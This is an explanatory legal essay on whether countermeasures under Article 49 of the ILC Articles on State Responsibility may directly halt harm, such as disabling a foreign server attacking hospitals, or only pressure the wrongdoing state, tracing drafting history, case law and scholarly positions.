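# Whether countermeasures may directly halt harm or only induce the wrongdoing state to comply

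## Countermeasures and the question of their purpose

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law excuses because it responds to another state's earlier breach. Deeks gives a simple example in *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures*: a state wrongly denies its treaty partner the right to run flights there, and the partner denies that state the same right for as long as the violation lasts. Few lawyers doubt that an injured state may do this, but they disagree about the purposes for which it may. Under the standard rule, a state may take countermeasures only to induce the wrongdoer to stop and to repair the harm. Some lawyers take this to permit only pressure on the wrongdoer. Others think the injured state may also end the harm itself, for instance by disabling a server in the wrongdoer's territory that is running an attack.

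### Enforcement without a world police

A person whose neighbour breaks a contract can go to court, and officials will enforce the judgment. States mostly lack that option. The UN Security Council can order measures, including armed force, but only to maintain or restore international peace and security. International courts can usually hear a dispute only if both states have accepted their jurisdiction. Dias (2024) explains in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* that, in all other cases, each state has to respond to violations of its own rights, within the limits of international law.

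States took countermeasures long before anyone wrote rules for them. These were called "reprisals", a term that also covered armed retaliation. Tsagourias (2015), in *The Law Applicable to Countermeasures against Low-Intensity Cyber Operations*, takes the classic definition from the Naulilaa arbitration of 1928, a case about German attacks on Portuguese forts in Angola after Portuguese soldiers had killed and wounded German officers. The arbitrators described a reprisal as self-help by an injured state after its demand has gone unsatisfied, aimed at reparation or a return to legality. The term "countermeasures" came into use in the late 1970s for peaceful reprisals.

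Self-help suits strong states better than weak ones, and much of the law on countermeasures exists to contain that problem. In *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024), Chen, Coco and colleagues, a joint group of Chinese and European experts, agree that the right to take countermeasures is well established and open to abuse, but they disagree about computer operations. The Europeans apply the existing rules by default, while the Chinese experts first want to know that every restriction works as well online as it does elsewhere. The Chinese experts compare this to electronic signatures, which the law accepts only if they identify the signer and the signer's intention as a handwritten signature would.

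### Breach, attribution and what the wrongdoer owes

The main text is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The commission is a UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. Its Articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely treat them as largely reflecting customary law, the unwritten rules that arise when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. It is less certain that some of the conditions on countermeasures reflect customary law. Dias records that, during the drafting, the United States told the commission that the conditions other than necessity and proportionality were "far from clear".

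The remaining terms can be explained with an example in which an agency of State A is running a cyber operation that is shutting down hospitals in State B. *Hacking Back and International Law* (Lahmann 2020) opens with a similar real attack, which in March 2020 crippled the systems of Brno University Hospital, a major Czech centre for COVID-19 testing, for days. It then adds the hypothetical detail that the authorities find the server controlling the attack and that it is abroad.

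A state commits an internationally wrongful act when its conduct breaches an obligation that binds it and is attributable to it, meaning that the conduct legally counts as the state's own. Anything a state's own organs do counts as its conduct, even if they exceed their orders, so the agency's operation is A's operation. The acts of private hackers count only in narrower circumstances, chiefly where they act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 2022, for example, two criminal groups based in Russia used ransomware to paralyse customs, payroll and health systems in Costa Rica. On Dias's analysis, Costa Rica could have taken countermeasures only if the attack was attributable to a state or if some state had breached its own duty to prevent it.

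B is the injured state because A owed the obligation to B. A is the responsible state, and its breach creates new duties, which the second part of the Articles sets out. A must stop the operation if it is still going on, which is the duty of cessation, and must make full reparation. Reparation can mean restitution, such as unlocking the hospitals' records; compensation for financial loss; or satisfaction, such as an apology, for injury that restitution and compensation do not make good.

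### The rule and its conditions

Under article 22 of the adopted Articles, an act towards another state is not wrongful to the extent that it is a valid countermeasure against that state. The commission's commentary chapter, *Countermeasures*, and a United Nations draft of the same commentary call this provision article 23.

Article 49(1) restricts both the target and the purpose of countermeasures: "An injured State may only take countermeasures against a State which is responsible for ..."

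The obligations "under part two" are cessation and reparation, so B's right to take countermeasures does not lapse when the hospitals reopen if reparation is still owed. The commission explained in *Countermeasures* that otherwise a state could commit a serious breach, end it, refuse all compensation and be immune from countermeasures. The word "only" limits the aim of countermeasures as well as their target.

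The Articles attach further conditions:

- A breach must already have occurred, so a state cannot use countermeasures against one that it merely expects.
- The injured state may set aside only obligations that it owes to the responsible state, not those it owes to anyone else.
- Countermeasures may not involve the threat or use of force, and they may not affect fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals, other rules from which no state may depart, or the inviolability of diplomats.
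- They must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question.
- They are temporary, and they must end once the responsible state has met its duties of cessation and reparation.
- As far as possible, they must leave the injured state able to resume the obligations it has suspended.
- Before it acts, the injured state must call on the responsible state to stop and make reparation, and it must announce its decision and offer to negotiate.
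- It must hold back, or suspend what it has begun, once the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, provided the responsible state takes part in good faith.

Under the wording of Article 52, an injured state taking urgent countermeasures "necessary to preserve its rights" need not announce them or offer to negotiate first, but it must still demand that the wrongdoing state comply. B would therefore have to tell A to stop, even if only minutes before acting. Some governments want more latitude for cyber operations.

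The test for an earlier breach is objective. If B's analysts blame A for an attack that another state carried out, B's response is not excused, even if the mistake was honest, and B becomes the wrongdoer.

A countermeasure can be proportionate without matching the original breach in kind or in economic harm. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal considered a dispute between France and the United States over air services. France had refused to let Pan Am switch to a different size of aircraft in London on its flights from the American west coast, and the United States responded by ordering a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The economic harm to the French side was rather greater, but the tribunal did not find the response clearly disproportionate because it weighed the principle at stake for American air transport policy as well as the airlines' losses.

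Reversibility is also a matter of degree, since the commission accepted that a state cannot always undo every effect of a countermeasure. A state that can choose between several lawful and effective measures should take one that lets it resume performance later. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that a countermeasure must aim to induce compliance and "must therefore be reversible". The court decided the case on proportionality and did not have to apply the reversibility requirement.

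### Two neighbours: retorsion and punishment

A state needs no legal excuse for retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful conduct such as cutting back diplomatic contacts or withdrawing voluntary aid. B may expel A's ambassador over the hospital attack, even out of plain anger, because B was always free to stop receiving an ambassador. The commission said explicitly that motive makes no difference in such cases. The limit in Article 49(1) matters only when B does something it has a legal duty not to do.

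Countermeasures may not be used to punish. The commission called countermeasures a form of inducement and warned that irreparable damage to the responsible state could amount to a penalty for non-compliance. A grossly disproportionate measure can be evidence of a punitive aim. Lawyers largely agree on this limit, though Dias concedes that retaliation and restoration can be hard to tell apart in practice.

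Tribunals enforce the requirement that a countermeasure aim to induce compliance. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal heard a claim by Archer Daniels Midland and another company against Mexico over a tax. Mexico defended the tax as a countermeasure against the United States, which it said had violated the North American Free Trade Agreement. The tribunal found on the facts that Mexico had not enacted the tax to induce American compliance, and rejected the defence on that ground. It also found the tax disproportionate.

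B could disable the server solely to protect patients in danger, without intending to punish A. The ban on punishment therefore does not determine what B may do about the server.

### Four responses to the hospital attack

Suppose that B has correctly identified A as the attacker and has demanded, without result, that A stop. It also owes A a debt payment of $50 million under a treaty between them. B is considering four responses:

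1. It withholds the $50 million until the attack stops.
2. It blocks the websites of several government departments in A, none of which has anything to do with the attack, until the attack stops.
3. It disables the server that controls the attack.
4. It keeps the $50 million as compensation for the damage to its hospitals.

Suppose also that each response would break an obligation that B owes to A. This is clear for the debt but less certain for the websites and the server, because states have not settled whether a minor intrusion into foreign computers violates international law at all. Lahmann notes the dispute over whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a state can breach. If disabling the server broke no rule, it would be retorsion, and B would not need to justify it as a countermeasure.

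Withholding the payment and blocking the websites are both forms of pressure. They give A's government a reason to call off its agency but don't themselves restore any hospital systems, and they fail if the government decides to endure them. Disabling the server ends the attack and keeping the money compensates B, whatever A's government decides, so both are direct action.

Whether a countermeasure is direct action or pressure does not depend on the technology or the asset involved. Blocking the websites is a cyber operation but only applies pressure, while a finance ministry takes direct action when it keeps the $50 million as compensation. Withholding the same $50 million until the other state complies is pressure, because the withholding state still intends to pay. Dias lists the refusal to pay sums due to the responsible state as an instance of direct action, without distinguishing between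 withholding the money temporarily and keeping it.

Dias asks in general terms whether countermeasures may only induce the responsible state to comply, or whether the injured state may carry out the duties of cessation and reparation in that state's place. There are three possible answers. On the strict reading, countermeasures may work only through pressure. On the mixed reading, direct action is lawful if it also seeks to bring the responsible state back to compliance. On the broad reading, ending the harm or obtaining the remedy is a sufficient purpose.

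| Response | Strict reading | Mixed reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold $50 million until the attack stops | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Block unrelated government websites until the attack stops | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disable the controlling server | Not allowed | Allowed if B also seeks A's compliance | Allowed |
| Keep $50 million as compensation | Not allowed | Allowed if B also seeks A's compliance | Allowed |

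"Allowed" here means only that the response has a permitted purpose; the other conditions still apply. If the server also runs a hospital in A, disabling it may be disproportionate or may endanger lives. If switching the server off temporarily is possible, B should not erase it. Keeping the money permanently also fits poorly with the requirement that countermeasures be temporary, and a defender of the broad reading has to explain that.

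The strict reading has an awkward result in this example, because it lets B interfere with government websites that have not harmed its hospitals but not with the one machine that is harming them. Defenders of this reading can reply that the law of countermeasures was never meant to cover every emergency, and that B may have other grounds for acting, such as necessity or, if the attack is grave enough, self-defence.

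Under the mixed reading, the outcome depends on what else B is trying to achieve. A could restart the attack from another machine and still owes reparation, so B can disable the server as one step in getting A to give up the operation and pay for the damage. If B wants only to stop the immediate harm and has no interest in what A does next, disabling the server falls outside the rule. Keeping the money is harder to justify on this reading. If the attack is over and the damage comes to exactly $50 million, B has collected everything it could claim in money. Unless B also wants an apology or a promise not to repeat the attack, there is little left for it to induce A to do.

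Dias adopts the mixed reading but qualifies it, writing that direct action is "arguably" open to injured states. Lahmann does not discuss the choice. He writes that countermeasures aim to induce compliance, and in the next sentence that Germany could hack back to "thwart or terminate" a foreign state's attack on a German hospital. On the strict reading, the second statement does not follow from the first.

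## What "in order to induce" means and how the words were chosen

The textual case for the strict reading rests on the words "in order to induce" in Article 49(1), which limit the purpose of a countermeasure. To induce people to do something is ordinarily to get them to do it, so the injured state must aim to get the responsible state to comply. If B disables the server used to attack its hospitals, the attack ends without A doing anything, and it would be odd to say that B has got A to comply.

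However, the words "in order to" specify the injured state's aim but not its means, so the mixed reading also fits the text. The broad reading fits worst, because a state that only wants the harm to end is not trying to induce anyone to act. Defenders of the broad reading have to show that the drafters meant more by "induce" than the word usually means, using the older law of reprisals and the papers of the International Law Commission.

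### Reprisals, from letters of marque to Naulilaa

Reprisals began as direct action. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, then the commission's special rapporteur on the subject (the member who prepares the reports and proposes the articles), traced them to the Middle Ages in his *Third Report on State Responsibility* (1991). A person who had suffered an injustice abroad and been formally refused redress by the foreign sovereign could ask his own sovereign for "letters of marque", which authorised him to act against the property of the foreign state's nationals, at home or at sea. Arangio-Ruiz described the aim as "securing direct reparation".

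Later only states could take reprisals, but they could still take compensation for themselves. Arangio-Ruiz quotes the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel as saying that when one nation refuses to pay a debt or repair an injury, the other may seize something belonging to it. The nation that seizes the property may use it for its own benefit until it receives payment, or keep it as a pledge until it has satisfaction. Using the property is close to direct action, while holding it as a pledge is pressure. Vattel called both reprisals and did not rank them.

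The Naulilaa arbitrators of 1928 required that a reprisal follow an earlier breach, aim at reparation or a return to legality, and not be out of all proportion to the act that prompted it. Their award is good evidence that a reprisal needed a proper aim, but weaker evidence on method, because the German reprisals in that case were attacks on forts, which do not themselves repair an injury. James Crawford, who became special rapporteur in 1997, noted in his *Third report on State responsibility* (2000) that the case concerned armed reprisals, not countermeasures in the commission's sense.

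In 1934 the Institute of International Law, a learned society of jurists, defined reprisals as measures meant to impose respect for the law on the wrongdoer "au moyen d'un dommage", by means of harm. Arangio-Ruiz found this ambivalent, since "impose" suggests coercion and "harm" suggests retribution. Neither coercion nor retribution describes a state collecting what it is owed. Under this definition, the harm brings the wrongdoer back to the law, which is closer to pressure than to direct action.

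Dias accepts that reprisals routinely involved direct action, including the use of force. When the commission took up the term "countermeasures", it explained in *Countermeasures* that the term covers the part of the old subject "not associated with armed conflict". A defender of the broad reading can therefore argue that countermeasures include everything reprisals did except force. That argument holds only if the commission did not also narrow the permitted purpose.

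### "Coercive" and "executive" measures in 1991

Arangio-Ruiz presented the distinction between pressure and direct action to the commission in 1991, ten years before it adopted the Articles. In a chapter of his report on the functions of reprisals and countermeasures, he sorted scholars partly by whether they allowed an "executive" function, in which the injured state uses the measure "to secure reparation directly". The alternative was a coercive function, in which the measure puts pressure on the wrongdoer's will.

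Scholars were divided:

- Andrea de Guttry saw reprisals as a form of pressure and as "indirect self-help", with no directly executive function.
- Elisabeth Zoller separated reparation, coercion and punishment as three purposes, and assigned only coercion to countermeasures.
- Omer Elagab and Pierluigi Lamberti Zanardi did not exclude an executive function.
- Christian Dominicé thought that the function depended on the timing. Against a continuing breach, a measure serves to stop the wrongful conduct and is temporary. Against a refusal to make reparation, it becomes executive or punitive, and final.

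In 1983, Willem Riphagen, the second-to-last rapporteur before Crawford, also appears to have recognised an executive purpose, as well as the purposes of coercion and preserving rights.

Arangio-Ruiz left the question open. He wanted an extensive study of state practice to see whether measures with different functions needed different rules. But his wording is the best evidence in these papers for the strict reading. When he explained de Guttry's view in 1991, he contrasted the executive function with coercion applied "in order to induce the offending State to comply with its obligations". He used the phrase to describe pressure as opposed to direct action, and almost the same phrase later became the rule.

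This evidence is limited because the phrase occurs in a footnote summarising another scholar's theory, and nothing in the report shows that the drafters of the later article took their wording from it. "Induce" is also a natural word for saying that countermeasures are not punishment, and whether they are was the more prominent dispute. Arangio-Ruiz gave the function of countermeasures its own heading in his next report, *Quatrième rapport sur la responsabilité des États* (1992). Dias cites that part of the report for the majority view that countermeasures aim simply to restore compliance with international law. Someone can hold that view, and so reject punishment, without having decided whether the injured state may end a breach itself.

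### The 1996 draft and its interim measures of protection

In 1996 the commission finished its first complete draft and sent it to governments for comment. Article 47 of that draft already contained the purpose clause. Under this article, an injured state takes countermeasures when it does not comply with an obligation towards the wrongdoing state "in order to induce it to comply". The injured state could do so only while the wrongdoing state had not complied, and only as far as that state's response to the injured state's demands made necessary.

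That last condition fits the idea of countermeasures as pressure, because it made how far the injured state could go depend on the other state's response. Crawford took it to imply a dialogue between the two. The accompanying commentary was broader. Crawford quotes it as limiting the purpose of countermeasures to "the pursuit by the injured State of cessation and reparation", which also covers a state that switches off a server or keeps a debt payment.

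Article 48 of the draft required the injured state to negotiate before it took countermeasures, but it exempted "interim measures of protection" that were "necessary to preserve its rights". This category may at first seem to have been made for direct action, since disabling a server to save hospital patients is a measure of protection in the ordinary sense of the words.

The commission created the category of provisional measures to resolve a disagreement about timing. Its members agreed that states should try to settle disputes peacefully, but disagreed about whether a state had to try this before taking any countermeasures. A wrongdoer could drag out negotiations, and some measures work only if the injured state takes them at once. The commentary's example was an asset freeze, which is of little use once the owner has moved the money. So the draft let the injured state take provisional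 measures first. The commentary contrasted temporarily detaining property with confiscating it, and suspending a licence with revoking it. These examples distinguish temporary measures from permanent ones, but not measures that end the breach from those that press the wrongdoer to end it, since a temporary freeze is a typical form of pressure.

Most governments that commented on the category found it hard to apply. Argentina thought that interim measures differed from other countermeasures only in degree or duration. Germany feared that states would use the new label to get around the traditional limits on reprisals, and Ireland expected it to cause more disagreement. The United Kingdom objected that the name suggested a false link with the interim measures that the International Court of Justice can order. The United States asked whether such measures would be unlawful without the earlier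 breach. If not, states did not need the category, and if so, it was unclear how anyone would apply it. Denmark, writing for the Nordic countries, was the exception and wanted the concept specifically mentioned.

Crawford agreed that the name "interim measures of protection" was confusing but kept the idea. He preferred a French text that let the injured state provisionally take such countermeasures "as may be necessary to preserve its rights" once it had notified the other state. The adopted Articles do not use the term, but the exception for urgent countermeasures in Article 52 serves much the same function. That exception does not add a new purpose to the one in Article 49.

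### Crawford's account of coercion

Crawford's 2000 report explains what "induce" was supposed to mean. Governments were arguing about a draft ban on "extreme economic or political coercion", and he pointed out that countermeasures are coercive by definition, since a state takes them to induce another state to do something it is "obliged but unwilling to do". On this account, a countermeasure is meant to overcome the responsible state's unwillingness so that the state itself acts. Disabling the server stops the attack whether or not A is willing to stop it, at least until A finds another machine.

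The same idea appears in Crawford's treatment of necessity. The United States wanted proportionality to depend on whether a countermeasure was "tailored to induce the wrongdoer to meet its obligations". Crawford replied that this was a requirement, but that it belonged to the separate question of whether the measure was necessary. He described a measure as necessary, in this sense, if the target state is unlikely to comply without it. To meet that test with the server, B would have to argue that A will not call off the operation as long as it works, and that losing the server will change A's mind. If B argued only that patients were in danger, it would not address whether A is likely to comply without the measure.

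Crawford also criticised the 1996 definition as too broad. Taken literally, it covered confiscating another state's property or destroying its embassy, and he found it hard to see how such acts could be "instrumental in ensuring compliance". This counts against keeping the $50 million. But he may have objected to confiscation and destruction because they are permanent, since he went on to discuss reciprocity and reversibility as possible limits and warned that irrevocable damage would amount to punishment. That objection would not apply to a temporary shutdown of the server, so his criticism does not settle whether all direct action is excluded.

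### "Only", "instrument" and "procure"

The final text of 2001 kept "in order to induce" and added "only", which was not in the corresponding 1996 sentence. The commission gives two explanations of the addition in *Countermeasures*. It first distinguishes an instrument for achieving compliance from a punishment, and in the next sentence says that "only" marks the limited object and exceptional nature of countermeasures. Later it says that the word applies to both target and purpose, and is intended to convey that a state may take countermeasures only against the state that committed the breach.

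<br>

The commission said that "only" excludes punishing the wrongdoer and acting against third states. It did not mention an injured state ending the breach itself. But "only" in a purpose clause rules out a second, independent purpose. This is a serious problem for the broad reading, which treats ending the harm as a sufficient purpose. The mixed reading avoids the problem because it still requires B to be seeking A's compliance when it disables the server.

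The commission's word "instrument" goes back to Arangio-Ruiz, who divided the consequences of a breach into substantive ones, such as cessation and reparation, and "instrumental" ones, the measures an injured state may take against the wrongdoer. Crawford adopted this vocabulary. If B keeps the $50 million as compensation, the distinction disappears, since the measure is itself the reparation it was supposed to bring about. The distinction is clearer when the server is disabled, because A still owes reparation afterward.

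In a July 2001 draft of the commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) explained why an injured state need not answer a breach by suspending the same obligation. Where human rights were concerned, it wrote, such a reaction would be unlikely to have "any instrumental effect of inducing the responsible State to comply". Here a measure is "instrumental" if it changes what the responsible state does. The final commentary makes the point about human rights differently and omits the phrase, so the draft is only a clue to how the Commission used the word.

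The word "procure" supports the view that countermeasures may directly halt harm. The chapter on countermeasures opens by describing them as measures taken "in order to procure cessation and reparation", and the commission repeats the verb when it explains why they must be temporary. One can procure a thing by getting somebody else to supply it or by obtaining it oneself, so B could fairly say that it had procured an end to the attack by disabling the server. The verb's object is also different, since the injured state procures cessation and reparation, whereas under Article 49 it induces compliance.

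The July draft also states that countermeasures may serve "to ensure cessation of a continuing wrongful act", which seems as open to direct action as "procure". But one sentence earlier the commission wrote of ensuring "the performance of these obligations", meaning those of the responsible state. In the paragraph before that, it called countermeasures "a form of inducement, not punishment" and said that they should end once they have induced that state to comply. The commission used "induce", "procure" and "ensure" in passages about punishment, duration and reparation without noting any difference between them. The word "procure" is therefore weak support for a theory of direct action, and the commentary explains the article's wording but does not replace it.

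### Dias's wider sense of "induce"

Dias makes the fullest textual argument for allowing direct action. She writes that it is "not a stretch of language" to read "to induce" as including "to obtain" or "to secure" compliance with international law. She notes that several governments used such language in their comments on the Articles, and that the commission's reports treated direct and indirect countermeasures as equivalent in nature.

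Her reading of the verb is plausible, but it supports her conclusion less than it seems to. Even if Article 49 allowed countermeasures "in order to secure" compliance, the compliance would still have to be the responsible state's, and it would still be an open question whether A complies when B switches off A's server. Arangio-Ruiz's report used the same verb for both kinds of measure, saying that an executive measure serves to "secure" reparation directly and that de Guttry's pressure aims at "securing" a change in the offending state's conduct. The two are distinguished by the word "directly", which Article 49 does not contain.

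Governments' comments have the same weakness. Crawford reports that some governments wanted countermeasures "aimed at restitution and reparation or compensation", and that France proposed ending them once the injured state had "obtained" full reparation. Dias has this kind of language in mind, and also cites interventions by Chile, Italy, Thailand, the United States and others in the General Assembly's legal committee. But speaking of obtaining or securing compliance does not commit a delegate to a view on who must bring it about. Ireland, for example, used "obtain" for what an injured state should normally seek through negotiation, where the wrongdoer has to agree.

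Her claim about the commission's reports is weaker. She supports it with several paragraphs of Crawford's report, and they deal with other matters:

| Paragraphs of Crawford's report | Subject |
|---|---|
| 326 | The 1996 definition is too broad; confiscation and destruction are hard to justify |
| 328 | Why an injured state need not respond in kind |
| 330–331 | Whether a countermeasure and its effects must be reversible |
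| 358(a)–(b) | Countermeasures are temporary; "interim measures of protection" is an unclear term |

None of these paragraphs compares direct with indirect measures, and the first counts against some direct action. Dias also cites paragraph 20 of the earlier commentary on prohibited countermeasures. As Crawford quotes it, that paragraph uses the phrase "indirect result", but the phrase refers to inhumane consequences for people in the target state, so the distinction is between intended and incidental effects.

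Dias also suggests that some states wanted to drop the interim measures of protection because of this equivalence. The passages she cites from Crawford give different reasons, chiefly that the term was unclear and the category hard to tell apart from ordinary countermeasures. Argentina's remark that the two did not differ in nature comes closest to her suggestion. It supports the view that the law has a single category of countermeasure with a single purpose, but it doesn't show whether direct action serves that purpose.

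The argument still supports a more modest claim, that the drafters used several verbs loosely and did not write a rule against direct action. That is enough to support Dias's cautious conclusion, since she would allow direct action only where it also seeks to induce compliance.

### The soft drinks case

A World Trade Organization panel read "induce" more narrowly. In 2005, in *Mexico—Tax Measures on Soft Drinks and Other Beverages*, it considered the same Mexican tax that the arbitrators judged in 2007. Mexico relied on an exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade for measures "necessary to secure compliance with laws or regulations" that are consistent with the agreement. It argued that the tax was meant to secure American compliance with the North American Free Trade Agreement.

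The European Communities, a third party in the dispute, objected that Mexico's interpretation would make the exception permit countermeasures without the strict conditions that normally apply to them. The panel also rejected the interpretation. The panel read "to secure compliance" as "to enforce compliance" and concluded that the exception concerns action within a state's own legal system, not action between states.

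In paragraph 8.180, the panel supported its view by observing that the Articles "do not speak of enforcement" when they deal with countermeasures and instead use the words "in order to induce". It added that the commentary does not use the notion of enforcement either, except for procedures within the European Union. The panel's reading poses a difficulty for Dias, who brings "secure" within the meaning of "induce", because the panel treated "secure" as equivalent to "enforce" and contrasted both with "induce".

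In March 2006, the Appellate Body upheld the panel's conclusion that the exception did not cover Mexico's tax. That conclusion does not depend on the contrast between inducing and enforcing, which the panel had offered only as further support for its reading of the trade agreement. Upholding the conclusion therefore does not amount to endorsing paragraph 8.180 as a statement of the law on countermeasures.

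The panel's paragraph would prove little about direct action even if the Appellate Body had adopted every word. The panel was interpreting a trade exception, and it reasoned that a state enforces rules within its own legal system but can only try to induce another state to follow them. Mexico's tax put pressure on the United States but did not itself give Mexico the performance it said it was owed under the free trade agreement, so the panel had no reason to ask whether an injured state may take the remedy for itself. The panel also did not discuss "procure" and "ensure", which the commission used even though it avoided "enforce".

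The textual evidence is thus strongest against the broad reading. It somewhat favours the strict reading over the mixed one, mainly because of Arangio-Ruiz's contrast in 1991 and Crawford's account of coercion. But neither man proposed a ban on direct action in those passages, and the commission did not include direct action among the forbidden countermeasures it listed in Article 50.

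## The arguments over acting in the wrongdoer's place

The wording of Article 49(1) allows more than one reading, so lawyers also argue from the rest of the Articles and from the consequences of letting injured states act in the wrongdoer's place. Federica Paddeu, an international lawyer at Cambridge, defends the strict reading in *Transferring Russian Assets to Compensate Ukraine*, a Just Security essay on whether states could justify giving frozen Russian money to Ukraine as a countermeasure. Dias defends the mixed reading. Fewer lawyers have given reasons for the broad reading, but several of the arguments for direct action support it better than the mixed one.

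### Whose duty it is to stop

Paddeu's main objection to direct action is that countermeasures are not "a mechanism of substitute performance". Spelled out, her argument has four steps:

1. The only permitted purpose of a countermeasure is to get the responsible state to comply with its duties of cessation and reparation.
2. Those duties bind the responsible state and nobody else.
3. A state complies with a duty by itself doing what the duty requires.
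4. When B disables A's server or helps itself to A's money, B has acted and A has done nothing.

So B has obtained the result compliance would have produced, without any compliance by A. Paddeu supports this by distinguishing between inducing someone, which means giving that person a reason to act, and inducing something, which means causing it to happen. Article 49 is about inducing a state, and she notes that the French text of the International Court's Danube judgment uses "inciter", to incite or encourage. Similarly, the soft drinks panel described states taking countermeasures as trying "to persuade other states to respect their obligations" (quoted in Miron, 2022, *Countermeasures and Sanctions*).

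A defender of direct action can object to the third step that the breach ends when the hospitals' systems come back, whoever restores them. Article 52 gives this some support, since an injured state may have to suspend its countermeasures once the wrongful act "has ceased", whoever ended it. But Article 53 uses a different condition, that the responsible state has complied. The drafters therefore had wording for the end of a breach, whatever its cause, and in the purpose clause they wrote of a state's compliance instead. Paddeu's argument is stronger on this point.

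Paddeu's argument is weaker against the mixed reading, which doesn't require anyone to treat B's act as A's compliance. Suppose A could have a new server running within hours, but drops the operation because B has shown that it will shut down the next one too. A has then decided to stop for a reason that B gave it, which is inducement in Paddeu's sense. She would still exclude a measure that secures B's rights "even without the cooperation of the responsible State", so the dispute narrows to measures that both secure B's rights directly and induce A to comply.

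### Withheld performance and the promise of relief

Article 49(2) limits countermeasures to "the non-performance for the time being" of the injured state's obligations towards the responsible state. The commission explained in *Countermeasures* that the injured state "effectively withholds performance" of something it owes. A strict reader can argue that withholding means the injured state stops giving the responsible state something and can start giving it again, as with a debt payment, whereas disabling a server is something it does to the responsible state.

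The contrast fails because many obligations are duties to refrain. If B has a duty to leave A's computers alone, it withholds performance by interfering with them. Blocking A's government websites and freezing its assets are also interferences, yet no strict reader objects to either on this ground. The commission gave freezing assets as an example of a countermeasure.

The words "for the time being" in Article 49(2) matter more. Paddeu notes that the obligation stays in force and only its performance stops. She describes countermeasures as "shields and not swords", which means they cannot extinguish the other state's rights. Keeping the $50 million as compensation extinguishes a right, because it treats the debt as gone. Switching off A's server for a week looks more like temporarily withholding the payment, since B's duty to respect A's systems continues and B can resume performing it. Article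 49(2) thus separates temporary measures from final ones, and some direct action is temporary.

Dias writes that even when a state has confiscated assets, it could, at least in theory, revoke the seizure and return the goods or repay the cash once the responsible state complies. This meets the requirement of temporariness in Article 49(2), but it makes the seizure a form of pressure. If B will return the $50 million when A pays for the hospitals, B is holding the money as a pledge and must give up the claim that it has already collected its compensation.

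Article 53 raises a different problem because it requires B to end the countermeasure as soon as A has complied. Paddeu links this requirement to how countermeasures work. They combine a "stick", the disadvantage imposed on a state for defiance, with a "carrot", the possibility of removing that disadvantage. A state has a reason to comply only if complying will improve its position. An act that is already finished leaves the state in the same position whatever it does next, so there is no carrot.

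The withheld debt fits this account fully, because A gets its money by calling off the attack and repairing the damage. Destroying the server doesn't fit. Temporarily disabling it falls in between, since B can offer to restore access, but the strength of that incentive depends on what else A uses the server for. If the server also handles the agency's ordinary traffic, A will want it back. If A used it only for the attack, A won't need it after giving up the attack, so the offer gives A no reason to comply. B therefore has the least leverage when it disables a server used only for the attack, even though disabling that kind of server does the least harm to anyone.

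B can still offer another form of relief by promising to leave A's replacement servers alone once A complies. The countermeasure would then be a course of conduct that B can stop, with the single shutdown as its first step. This answers Paddeu's objection for some direct action, but only where B can continue its operation and A knows that it can.

### Demand and warning

Another argument for the strict reading rests on Article 52, which requires a demand, notice and an offer to negotiate. Each step gives the wrongdoer a chance to change course, which makes sense if the whole procedure is meant to influence its decision. The warning is itself part of the pressure, since A may comply to avoid losing $50 million. But if B announces that it is about to disable a server, A can move the attack to another machine. The ordinary procedure would often defeat direct action, which suggests that the drafters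 did not have it in mind.

The history of reprisals weakens this argument, since letters of marque also required an earlier refusal of redress and still authorised direct action. A prior demand gives the wrongdoer the first chance to meet its obligations, which is reasonable whether the injured state then pressures it or acts in its place. The need for surprise does not distinguish direct action either, since an asset freeze also needs it.

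The exception for urgent countermeasures covers both cases. Costa Rica goes further and holds that a state can skip procedural requirements where meeting them would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure. Such a rule would help a state that wants to freeze an account as much as one that wants to disable a server, so we can infer little from the procedure or its exceptions about which kind of measure the Articles allow.

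### Private justice

The policy case for the strict reading starts from the absence of a judge. B decides for itself that A has broken the law, and may be mistaken or dishonest. If B only applies pressure, A can refuse to comply, endure the pressure and dispute the accusation. If B acts directly, it enforces its own judgment before anyone else has reviewed it, and powerful states are best able to do this.

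The first premise comes from the French scholar Denis Alland, who, as quoted by White in *Countermeasures and Sanctions*, calls countermeasures "a mechanism of private justice". Alland considers them dangerous because they are "self-assessed", meaning that any state can break its obligations based on its own claims. White's example is the embargo that Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt imposed on Qatar in June 2017. The four states accused Qatar of supporting terrorism and demanded, among other things, that it close the Al Jazeera television network. White doubts that these measures were countermeasures in the narrow sense, but he thinks they show what happens when states that declare themselves victims act as "judge, jury, and executioner".

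In an older example, the Don Pacifico affair of 1850, the British navy blockaded the Greek port of Piraeus after Greece refused to compensate a British subject whom a mob had injured. *Third-party countermeasures* treats the affair as typical of the abuse that people associate with unilateral coercion. Jackson and Paddeu, in *The Countermeasures of Others*, add that powerful states often took reprisals against weaker ones on spurious or trivial claims, and that states with this experience wanted countermeasures left out of the Articles or tightly restricted. In 1992 Brazil told the General Assembly's legal committee that to recognise countermeasures "meant denying the equality of States". By Paddeu's account, the commission reduced the purposes of countermeasures to inducement alone because it wanted to avoid punishment, prevent the abuses that come with self-judgment, and keep disputes from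 getting worse.

Both examples involve pressure, which the strict reading allows, so they don't support a ban on direct action in particular. Britain blockaded Piraeus to make Greece pay, and the Gulf states wanted Qatar to close a broadcaster. Other rules prohibit a naval blockade like Britain's. Alland's concern about self-assessment applies just as much to B's decision to withhold the $50 million. Strong states may even have a greater advantage in economic pressure than in direct action, since a small country can hardly damage a great power's economy but might be able to disable one server.

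Liyu Feng, in Völkerrechtsblog's *(Re)focusing Equality* (2025), doubts that computers will help weak states, arguing that countermeasures in this field are becoming the privilege of a few technologically advanced states. Her argument is supported by Costa Rica's experience in 2022, when it had to ask Microsoft and several governments for help just to defend its own systems. On the other side, Jackson and Paddeu quote an Argentine delegate who told the same UN committee that, without countermeasures, an injured state might be unable to end wrongful acts "in a timely manner". Weak states have an interest both in limiting self-help and in having some of it available while the harm continues.

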